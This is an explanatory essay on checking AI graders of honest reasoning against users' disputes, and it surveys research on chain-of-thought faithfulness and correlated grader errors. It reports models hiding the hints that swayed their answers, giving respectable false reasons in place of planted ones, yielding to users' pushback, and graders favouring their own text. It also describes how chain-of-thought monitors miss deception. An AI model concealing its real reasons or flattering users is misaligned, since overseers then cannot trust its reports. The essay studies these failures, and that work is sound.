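# Calibrating AI graders of honest reasoning against users' disagreement with their scores

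## What does it mean to calibrate a grader with users' disagreement?

An AI grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is a language model that scores or labels a text under written instructions. The written criteria it applies are its rubric. Developers use graders largely because people are slow and expensive. RAND, an American research organisation, says costly human grading is a common bottleneck in evaluating language models on open-ended tasks. Most graders mark answers for correctness or helpfulness, but a grader can also score reasoning for honesty. By one of several definitions, reasoning is honest if the author presents what they believe, and what led them to the conclusion, without misleading the reader.

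Nobody has an answer key for honesty scores. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Skeptik* when they built a browser extension that underlines possible fallacies in news articles. They knew of no dataset that labels the fallacies in individual sentences, so they used a media-rating company's reliability scores for whole articles instead. Across 3,825 articles, the number of flagged fallacies per 1,000 words correlated with reliability at about −0.30. This shows that less reliable articles tend to get more flags, as expected, but not that any particular flag is correct. Checking the grader against another AI system won't catch errors that both make.

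The proposal is to let users dispute the grader's scores and to treat their disputes as ground truth, the labels used to judge whether the grader is right. Calibrating the grader then means adjusting it, or the figures computed from its scores, to match those labels.

### The loop, on an invented site

Imagine a site called Plainspoken, where people post arguments about local politics. A grader scores each argument's honesty from 0 to 100 and flags anything below 50 as "misleading". Under one line of the rubric, an argument loses points if its author leaves out a known fact that would change a reader's mind. A resident posts that the town should keep its new bus lane because buses have run 20% faster since it opened. The grader gives the post 81. Another resident remembers that the lane opened in the first week of the school holidays, when the roads empty anyway, and that the author sits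 on the transport committee, which discussed this.

1. The grader scores the argument, and the site shows the score with a short explanation.
2. The second resident disputes the score, which makes it a *contested score*. The site records her reason and her own verdict, "dishonest". That verdict is a *human label*. People can also supply human labels for scores that nobody contests.
3. Reviewers examine the dispute under a fixed procedure (here they would want the committee's minutes) and reach an *adjudicated label*.
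4. The site uses the adjudicated labels to correct something. It can revise the grader, or it can leave the grader alone and correct the figures that it publishes, such as the share of posts that mislead.
5. The site tests the result on a *held-out set*: arguments that people have labelled and that played no part in the correction. Then the loop starts again.

Disputes come only from people who choose to complain, so Plainspoken also needs an *audit sample*, a random set of arguments that humans label whether or not anyone disputed their scores.

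It matters a good deal who reviews the disputed scores. The simplest option is to let the reader argue with the grader in a chat window. *My Grade is Wrong!* (2024), which describes a framework for contesting AI-given essay grades, warns that language models often abandon a correct response when a user pushes back with an illogical argument. A site that settled disputes this way would end up measuring readers' persistence. Human reviewers tend to shift their judgement towards a score they can already see. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of exams conducted by chatbot, avoided that problem by having its two authors regrade the same ten cases independently, without seeing the machine's grade.

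Correction may need few labels if the grader's main error is being too harsh overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI essay scores with human ones. Two models whose scores correlated equally well with the human scores still differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Between 30 and 100 human-scored essays were enough to remove most of the error that adjusting the scale can remove. However, the study tested grading of essay quality, not honesty, and adjusting the scale won't fix a grader that misses hidden omissions. The study also found that an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale, which is a reason to repeat the test in step 5. Plainspoken's grader could pass its test in March and fail in April because a supplier changed the model.

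### Where the idea comes from

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five tools in *Design Sketches* (December 2025), and two of them are graders of roughly this kind. One is "rhetoric highlighting", which would check a web page as someone reads it. The software would split the text into explicit and implied claims, fetch the relevant passages of any works cited, and run classifiers for rhetorical problems (selective quoting, insinuation, buried assumptions, misused statistics). It would then estimate how serious each problem is and underline the ones worth showing. In a writing mode, it would warn authors before they publish.

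Forethought estimates that an hour's reading covers about 600 sentences. Grading them with five model calls each would use about 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, possibly far more. No editor could check 600 verdicts an hour, but readers are already looking at the sentences, which is the main appeal of disputes as a source of labels.

The other tool is a set of "epistemic virtue evals", public benchmarks that would rank AI models on qualities such as clarity, resistance to flattering the user, and avoidance of manipulation. One proposed test extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to a model's answer and checks each against sources, with a penalty for statements that can be read as false. Forethought wants developers to compete on these rankings, which would make a bad grader more harmful because companies would train towards its mistakes. It suggests changing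 the evaluation methods periodically to make them harder to game. Forethought comes close to describing the dispute loop in its advice on a related tool, which scores public figures on their track records. It advises builders to revise an automated method until "engaged readers/reviewers find it highly reliable".

That requires enough readers. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) shared the sketches from *Some tools for collective epistemics* on a discussion forum, where one commenter replied that browser extensions almost never spread widely and that crowd moderation needs more people than most web pages will ever have. Plainspoken would have the same problem with an argument that only a few people read.

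Gooen's RoastMyPost already shows what the disputes look like. The application runs a blog post through a set of AI checkers, including one for facts and one for fallacies. In *Announcing RoastMyPost*, Gooen (2025) called the false positive rate "significant", described the fallacy checker as overly critical, and advised against treating the results as publicly authoritative.

One user, Aidan Kankyoku, soon reported that the tool had flagged a sentence in his introduction as a hasty generalisation, although most of the post went on to support it. It had also marked as unscientific a claim that he was quoting in order to criticise. Anthony DiGiovanni found that it faulted a statement for lacking empirical support when the statement was that some *other* claim lacks empirical support. The software splits posts into chunks and checks each one separately, which probably explains much of this.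 Gooen largely agreed with Kankyoku's complaints and said that he would tune the fallacy checker down. Another user, David Reinstein, suggested letting people vote the assessments up or down, as feedback that could improve the model.

RoastMyPost went from score to dispute, review and a promised correction in about two days, informally, in a comment thread. These disputes were also easy, because anyone could check that the supposedly missing support was on the page, and the people complaining had written the posts, so they knew where to look and had their own reasons to object. The bus-lane case is harder on both counts.

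Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole loop on honesty scores. Public Editor, a project that labels reasoning errors in the news, has volunteers complete a training course and then label its models' outputs to improve them, but its site gives no figures for the improvement. The nearest thing to a test comes from exam marking. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), students lodged 185 appeals over roughly 850 papers, and 137 of the appeals (74%) led to a changed grade. This suggests that complaints can find real errors, but language models helped to review the appeals, and the changed grades were not necessarily correct. The count also excludes any wrong grades that nobody appealed.

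### Do users' verdicts define honesty, or are they evidence of it?

Suppose 70 of 100 readers call the bus-lane argument dishonest. On the definitional reading of ground truth, their judgment makes it dishonest, because "dishonest" just means what readers, or some specified group of them, judge to be dishonest. On the evidential reading, the argument was honest or dishonest before anyone voted, and the 70 verdicts are evidence, possibly bad, that it was dishonest.

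For some tools, the definitional reading is plainly right. Another Forethought sketch describes a tool that would attach context notes to misleading content anywhere on the web. Classifiers would predict which notes a large consensus of readers will find helpful, and the "ground truth of actual reader reactions" would back up those predictions. Whether readers find a note helpful is a fact about readers, so their reactions are the right standard.

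*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also scores against people's judgements. The benchmark presents AI models with pairs of research proposals in AI safety and counts how often a model agrees with the preferences of experienced researchers. The researchers talked through their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only the labels they held with strong confidence. Even then, estimated agreement among the humans was 77% on 92 pairs, against 60% for the AI model Claude Fable 5. A site that took the definitional reading would have to make similar decisions about who votes, how to combine the votes and what to do when they split. It would not need a theory of human error, since the chosen group would be right by definition.

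The evidential reading has more requirements. It needs a definition of honest reasoning that doesn't mention votes. It also needs some arguments whose honesty or dishonesty is known independently of the votes. For example, Plainspoken's staff could write a few that deliberately leave out a crucial fact, then count how many readers notice. Finally, the reviewers must be able to overrule a majority.

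The meaning of a mismatch between a grader's scores and people's judgments depends on whether those judgments define good reasoning or are evidence of it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, assembled 3,563 peer reviews of scientific papers, scored under a rubric for the quality of their reasoning, and found no detectable alignment between those scores and the committees' decision tiers. The rubric would have failed if the committees' decisions defined good reasoning. If the decisions are evidence, the rubric or the committees could be wrong, or the scores and decisions could reflect different things, as Chen and colleagues argue.

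For honesty, the evidential reading looks mostly right, because readers' opinions don't determine what the bus-lane author believed or knew. On the other half of the definition, "without misleading the reader", readers' approval is weakest as evidence when the deception worked best, because a reader fooled by the omission will report that the argument seemed fine.

People's verdicts may still have to define how much an author can leave out before the omission counts as misleading, because a site has to get that threshold from somebody. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the disagreements that remained after regrading came from differences in how strictly graders credited knowledge that a student offered unprompted. None of the graders had misread a transcript.

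### Two meanings of "calibration"

Calibrating a grader with users' disagreement means adjusting its output to match human labels, as *LLM Judges as Raters* did with essay scores. The word has a different meaning in forecasting and much of machine learning, where a system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. As epistemic-bench, a small open benchmark, describes it, a model that is 90% sure should be correct about nine times in ten. Forethought's list of epistemic virtues also uses the word in this second sense.

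A grader can have either property without the other. If one argument in ten on Plainspoken is dishonest, a grader that gave every post a 10% chance of being dishonest would have perfectly matched confidence but would be useless for telling which posts are dishonest. A grader whose labels agreed with people's nearly all the time could still be overconfident, for example by assigning 99.9% certainty to every label.

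### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments on Plainspoken are dishonest according to the ground truth. The grader flags 70 of those 100, so its *sensitivity* is 70%. It leaves 810 of the 900 honest arguments unflagged, so its *specificity* is 90%. Even at these rates, it wrongly flags 90 honest arguments, so more than half of the 160 flags a reader sees are wrong. Something like this may explain the complaints about RoastMyPost, but Gooen gave no rates to check this against.

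Plain percentage agreement hides the problem even better. Suppose two raters each call 90% of items honest, and they agree on 90% of items. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "honest" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both "dishonest" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance alone. *Kappa* measures how much of the remaining room the raters actually covered:

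kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The correction for chance is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI graders on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all of them. In that study, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, 86.7% agreement between the grader and human annotators corresponded to a kappa of 0.71. The kappa formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement in the MT-Bench case and about 54% in the other.

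The two raters in the worked example both say "honest" on 85% of items, both say "dishonest" on 5%, and disagree on the other 10%. If we treat one rater as the ground truth and the other as the grader, the grader's specificity is about 94% and its sensitivity is 50%. The grader agrees with the human on 90% of items but misses half of the dishonest arguments.

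## Which kinds of dishonest reasoning can a reader see?

Sensitivity and specificity are meaningful only if the human labels are right, and a reader can't reliably label a fault she has no way of detecting. "Dishonest" covers at least four faults, and a reader needs different knowledge to detect each one. All four could occur in the bus-lane post.

| Fault | How it might look in the bus-lane post | What a reader would need to know |
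|---|---|---|
| Saying what one doesn't believe | The author privately thinks the lane has achieved nothing | What the author believes |
| Leaving out what drove the conclusion | The author backs the lane because their own committee proposed it, and found the 20% figure afterwards | What would have changed the author's mind |
| Misrepresenting evidence | The council measured a 20% gain on one route, and the author reports it for all buses | What the council's report says |
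| Arguing one-sidedly | The author leaves out the school holidays | The missing fact, and whether the author knew it |

The post itself supplies none of this in full. The council's report is at least a document that somebody can look up.

### What counts as honest reasoning

The working definition in the first section combined several standards: believing what you write, giving your real reasons, and not misleading the reader. Researchers tend to use only one of these.

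*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report from a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, treats an answer as honest if the chatbot believes it. The report uses the example of a chatbot in 1543 that has to say whether Copernicus is right. In one version, the chatbot reasons privately that heliocentrism is probably correct, but that the user is a clergyman and will be angry. In another, it reasons that the Pope has ruled against heliocentrism, so the theory must be false. Both versions then answer "Heliocentrism is false." The first answer is dishonest. The second is honest, but the report reserves the term "truth-seeking" for a chatbot that weighs the astronomical data against the Pope's ruling. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which reasoning produced it.

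People who study AI reasoning mostly use a different standard, *faithfulness*. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, a definition that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg. The first chatbot's answer is a lie, but its private reasoning is faithful because fear of the clergyman did produce that answer.

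Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label over 1,000 pieces of AI reasoning. The experts judged 189 of the 393 pieces with wrong answers to be faithful, and 185 of the 790 with correct answers to be unfaithful. A user may therefore be right that an argument is mistaken without having said anything about its honesty.

The standard of not misleading the reader requires the least knowledge of what the author was thinking. It also applies to people who mislead by accident, so a site has to decide whether its rubric should treat them as dishonest.

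### Evidence and one-sidedness

Misrepresented evidence is the easiest fault to catch if the reader has the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines AI models that answer questions about images while a user pushes them towards a wrong answer. Its rubric lists four signs that the reasoning has given in to the user. One is that the model's description of an unambiguous picture drifts towards the user's mistake, and a reader needs the picture to spot this. Another, which is mostly visible in the text, is that the model reasons its way to the right answer and then switches to the user's without citing anything new.

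A reader can also see bad logic, although people and graders can see it where there is none. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for blatantly illogical steps that models took without acknowledging them. When the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a fresh chat, it flagged a step in all 13 questions where humans had verified such an error. It also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so only about a quarter of its flags matched a verified error. The paper takes the 13 matches as a sign that strong models know when they are being illogical. With that many false alarms, a model's ability to flag a step looks like weak evidence that it knew the step was illogical when it wrote it. Similarly, a user who finds a bad step on Plainspoken has found an error that its author may have made in good faith.

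Readers can detect one-sidedness only in part. A reader who remembers the school holidays can point to them, and anyone can then confirm the dates, but whether the author also remembered them is again a question about what the author believed. Balance doesn't prove honesty, either. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) cites a popular guide to persuasion that advises speakers to admit a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences take the concession as a sign of honesty. A grader that gave points for concessions would reward people for following that advice.

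One-sidedness can also be a habit of mind, and then a single text can't reveal it. A reasoner without confirmation bias can't predict which way its next round of thinking will move it, so on average its belief afterwards should equal its belief before:

E[belief after reasoning | belief before] = belief before

Suppose that, on average, a model's confidence rises from 70% to 80% in claims it starts out believing and falls from 30% to 20% in claims it starts out doubting. Its reasoning is systematically confirming what it already thought. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes measuring this by checking how well a model's starting beliefs predict its later changes of mind. A single argument that raises the model's confidence from 70% to 80% is no evidence of bias, because good evidence would have the same effect.

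### Beliefs, and guessing them from the byline

A reader can detect insincerity in a text only when its author slips, for example by contradicting something they said elsewhere. Some tests of AI models avoid this problem by first establishing what the model believes, but a reader on Plainspoken can't do that with a neighbour. She usually has only the author's name and some idea of what such a person would think.

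The name of an argument's source also seems to influence AI graders. Loi gave several models identical arguments under different bylines. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two names. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered both scores. Loi thinks a likelier explanation is that an argument gets a lower score for strength when it seems out of character for its source, although the study didn't isolate that mechanism.

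Loi doesn't conclude that graders should ignore the source. When a claim can't be checked, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose by making it. The mistake is to combine judgments of the argument and its author in one score. A dispute form could ask "Is this argument misleading?" separately from "Do you think the author believes it?" Its designers could then treat answers to the second question with much more suspicion, particularly as readers may suspect the other side more readily than their own.

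### The chain of thought

A reader can sometimes see more than an AI author's finished argument, because many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If that text reliably showed how the model got to its answer, a reader could easily catch insincerity and hidden reasons.

In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), an AI rater read another model's chains of thought, cut off just before the decision, and predicted whether the model would recommend honesty or deception. The rater was right about 97% of the time when the model recommended honesty and about 53% of the time when it recommended deception, a rate the paper describes as no better than chance. It is a little more encouraging that, in a sample split evenly between the two outcomes, a prediction of deception would be right about 95% of the time. But the rater still missed nearly half of the deceptive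 cases, some of them after almost 1,000 words of deliberation.

Nobody can watch the process that produces an answer directly, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models and 498 multiple-choice questions. It works like this:

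1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours B, that the model itself chose B in an earlier conversation, or that B comes from a stolen answer key.
3. If the answer changes, and changes to the hinted one, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
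4. For those cases only, a classifier reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8%. Young attributes the higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

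How often models acknowledged a hint that had swayed them depended on the type of hint: 79.4% of the time for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor, and 35.5% for their own supposed earlier answer. Young also ran a rough keyword search on the chain of thought and the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the final answer would usually not know there had been a hint.

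### Is an unmentioned hint a sign of dishonesty?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't record everything that happens in a large network, so it can leave something out without making anything up. In their experiments, at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They ran other tests on those cases, such as replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful cases passed one of these tests, so the written reasoning contributed to the answer.

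They also drew many samples per question and asked how often at least one of *k* chains of thought mentioned the hint. With *n* influenced samples, of which *c* mention it, the estimate is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. For one small model with the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that much of the silence is compression. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its chains of thought could reach 0.9 in sixteen tries, and a user normally sees one. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples barely helped.

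The objection is a good argument against calling a model deceptive, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know why the model said B. If the model chose B because of the professor's opinion and the text doesn't mention the professor, the reader will misunderstand why it chose B, whatever caused the omission.

A reader could ask a model why it gave its answer, but the explanation would be poor evidence of what drove that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a reason into a model's chain of thought as though the model had produced it, for example that it should leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because pseudo-scientists had co-opted his name. The models mostly complied. When the researchers then asked why the name was missing, Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and Qwen3-8B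 14%. When the planted reason was hatred of humans, the rates fell to 18%, 5% and 1%, and the models typically gave a more respectable reason instead, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true rates may be higher, since the researchers appear to have asked the question after every run, including those in which the model had kept the name. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the name in 44% of runs with the milder reasons.

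Even careful readers may not be able to tell which earlier sentences in a chain of thought a later one depended on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with degrees on chains of thought for simple maths problems. The researchers identified the dependencies by deleting one sentence at a time and having the model write the next part again. Participants had to pick the sentence that mattered from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and the best of them scored 48%. Neither taking longer over a question nor having a technical background helped.

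Participants weren't much more accurate when they agreed, either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that choice was right only about 40% of the time. The test was narrow, since a dependence between two sentences isn't the same as the cause of the final answer. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which a reader would have no good reason to pick. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that people mostly can't identify causes by reading a chain of thought.

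### The rate depends on the classifier

In step 4 of the hint experiment, a person or a program has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) ran three classifiers on all 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as a mention of the professor. The second used the same patterns, then had three AI models vote on whatever the patterns missed. The third used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer depended on the hint.

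| Classifier | All hints | Professor hint | Metadata hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% | 59.8% |
| Patterns, then panel | 82.6% | 97.3% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

Changing the classifier therefore moved the measured rate by 13 percentage points overall and by 43 for the professor hint, although the models' behaviour was the same. Kappa between the panel method and Sonnet was 0.06 for the professor hint, barely better than chance, and no higher than 0.42 for any hint. The models' ranking also depended on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

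Young attributes the disagreements to two meanings of "acknowledge". Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The text patterns classify this as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis, not the professor's suggestion, as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's seems better for grading honesty, because the experiment has already shown that the hint changed the answer, and "I also arrive at B" suggests that it didn't.

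This explanation fits the professor hint very well, since Sonnet was stricter in 883 of the 885 cases where it disagreed with the panel method. It fits the metadata hint less well. Sonnet accepted 297 chains of thought with that hint that the panel had rejected. According to *Lie to Me*, both worked from the same prompt, so they seem to have applied a single standard differently. The panel also saw only 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, which may have cut off some of the mentions. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate.

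### What the annotators of FaithCoT-Bench could observe

FaithCoT-Bench has human labels. Under its instructions, annotators judge whether a chain of thought "faithfully reflects the model's internal reasoning process", regardless of whether the answer is correct. They label it faithful, unfaithful or uncertain, and write a short explanation.

Shen and colleagues call the model's internal reasoning unobservable, so their annotators rely on eight visible signals to label it unfaithful. The two most common are skipping an essential step (24% of unfaithful cases) and dwelling on the chosen answer while neglecting the alternatives (20%). The second is one-sided argument, from which the annotators infer that the model settled on its answer first and found reasons later. They could be right, but a model that had weighed the alternatives and written up only the answer it chose would produce much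 the same text.

Two experts labelled the cases independently, then discussed their disagreements, cross-checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The final kappa was very high, between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it was measured after discussion and without the hardest cases. It suggests that two people can learn to apply the eight signals consistently. It doesn't show whether the signals track what happened inside the model, which Shen and colleagues list as future work.

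Some of the annotators' judgments in the published examples look like guesses. In one example, their whole explanation is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". In another, the model says that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators marked this as unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the earlier steps seem to support the conclusion. If a grader on Plainspoken gave that verdict, a user would have good reason to dispute it.

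### When an objection is evidence

A user's objection is strongest when she says that an author has misrepresented evidence, because she can attach the evidence. If the council's report gives the 20% figure for one route, reviewers can confirm that by reading the report, regardless of who complained or why. They can also check the factual part of a complaint about one-sidedness, such as whether the school holidays had started.

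The other half of that complaint, that the author knew, is a guess until someone finds a record of what the author knew. The committee's minutes might show that the holidays came up while the author was in the room. That would be evidence, but most of it would come from the minutes rather than the author's text. An accusation that the author doesn't believe their own argument needs similar evidence, such as an email or an earlier post in which the author says the opposite. Without it, reviewers should record the objection as a suspicion and keep it out of the ground truth.

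A reader's objection is weakest when it is about what really drove a conclusion. A human author may not know what drove their own conclusion, and for an AI author, the results from Levy and colleagues suggest that even a large majority of readers could easily be wrong. Such an objection can still be useful as a hypothesis. If a user suspects that a model praised the bus lane because the prompt mentioned that she was on the committee, the site can rerun the prompt several times without that detail and check whether the model still praises the bus lane.

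## Why is it not enough for one AI system to check another?

Readers can't see many kinds of dishonesty and have limited time, so a site may want a second AI model to check the first. Suppose Plainspoken runs every post through two graders from different companies, and they nearly always agree. They may still both be wrong, because the evidence suggests that graders' mistakes often aren't independent.

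### Agreement and accuracy

Two graders might each label posts "honest" or "dishonest" and be right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of posts and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every post but are still right only 80% of the time. Two perfect graders would also agree on every post, so Plainspoken can't tell from the agreement rate whether its graders are perfect or make the same errors.

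Let *b* be the share of posts that both graders get wrong. Then:

agreement = 0.6 + 2b

accuracy where they agree = (0.6 + b) / (0.6 + 2b)

If the graders' errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of posts (*b* = 0.04), and they are right on 94% of the posts they agree about. If *b* rises to 0.1, they agree more often, on 80% of posts, but are right on only 87.5% of those. So for a fixed accuracy per grader, the more often they agree, the less likely they are to be right when they do.

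*Circular grading* means checking a grader against labels produced or influenced by AI systems that make the same errors. When the grader and those systems misjudge a post in the same way, the grader's score matches the label, so the check misses the error.

### How many opinions does a panel contain?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real graders' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means that one model's mistakes tell you nothing about another's and 1 means that they make mistakes on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

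effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, since the formula gives at most 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes for a panel of any size. When Kohli had the models reason step by step before answering, their errors became slightly more correlated.

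Some of this overlap would happen even among graders with nothing in common, because some items are harder for everyone. Kohli used the 100 people's disagreement as a measure of difficulty and found that it explained 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset, and at most about a third on two others. But items can be hard for models without being hard for people, so this measure probably understates the role of difficulty.

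Using better models doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on a standard benchmark. Each was right 91–93% of the time. But their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent votes, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. For two graders that are each wrong 8% of the time, this means both are wrong on about 5% of items instead of 0.6%, so when one gets an item wrong, the other probably does too.

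Using a second grader from another company may not help much. In the same study, the error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI labelling for online shops, found a larger difference: 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its panel of 21 grader configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat each of its members. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member and sometimes did much worse (77.7% against 84.2% on one dataset). A panel can therefore be worth having, but its size is a poor guide to how much to trust it.

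Ignoring the overlap also makes weak evidence look strong. Hossain and colleagues made ten graders by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts. They had the graders vote on sets of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether one side was significantly better. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

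### How graders come to share errors

Models can prefer their own writing, which is called *self-preference*. If a resident drafts a post with the same model that grades it, the grader may overlook faults that the model itself introduced. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models for this bias:

1. Each model answered the same 100 questions.
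2. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points counted as equally good.
3. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.
4. The researchers subtracted how often the model chose a pre-selected answer both times when neither answer was its own.

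LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no bias. Seven of the 20 were poor at recognising even a much better answer, so their bias figures mean little, but only two of those seven were among the eight that favoured themselves. The quality of a model's own answers did not predict how fairly it judged.

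The weak point is step 2, where two AI models judged which answers were equally good. If LongCat's answers were better than those two models rated them, LongCat was right to choose them. Three human experts checked a deliberately difficult sample, and their groupings agreed with the models' on 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the two scoring models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has the same limitation, since it measures self-preference against the verdicts of three other AI models, so some of the research on biased AI graders is partly circular.

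A grader can also favour a model that learned from its writing. Developers often train a new "student" model on text that an existing model generated. If the grader is that existing model or a close relative, it may inflate the student's scores. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers, and then had both GPT-4o and Gemini judge the two copies against each other.

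Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 38%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. Li and colleagues averaged this excess over the two judges and got 23.6%. The excess was 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the models that wrote the training data, and 2.8% when they were more distant members of the same family.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, so they probably weren't favouring them knowingly. Style seems to account for much of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the excess fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in a later version of the test. The excess also tended to be larger on subjective questions, which is a concern for honesty scores.

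GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, by contrast, showed almost no preference leakage when the researchers paired them. The measure only compares the two judges with each other, so this result could mean either that neither favoured its student or that both favoured the same style.

Common training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but it is hard to isolate because companies rarely publish what they train on. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of one small grader that differed only in their random seed. The copies' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, which suggests that a common origin matters. But a common origin can't easily explain why the errors of leading models from different companies overlap even more, and Hossain and colleagues say that their experiments don't identify the cause.

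Finally, models sometimes write the standards used to judge other models. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, because some of its "correct" labels came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. A test against those labels would reward a grader for repeating the two models' mistakes. Similarly, if Plainspoken asked a model to write its rubric and the rubric didn't mention omitted facts, every grader that applied it would probably pass the bus-lane post, even if the graders had nothing else in common.

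### The Singapore study

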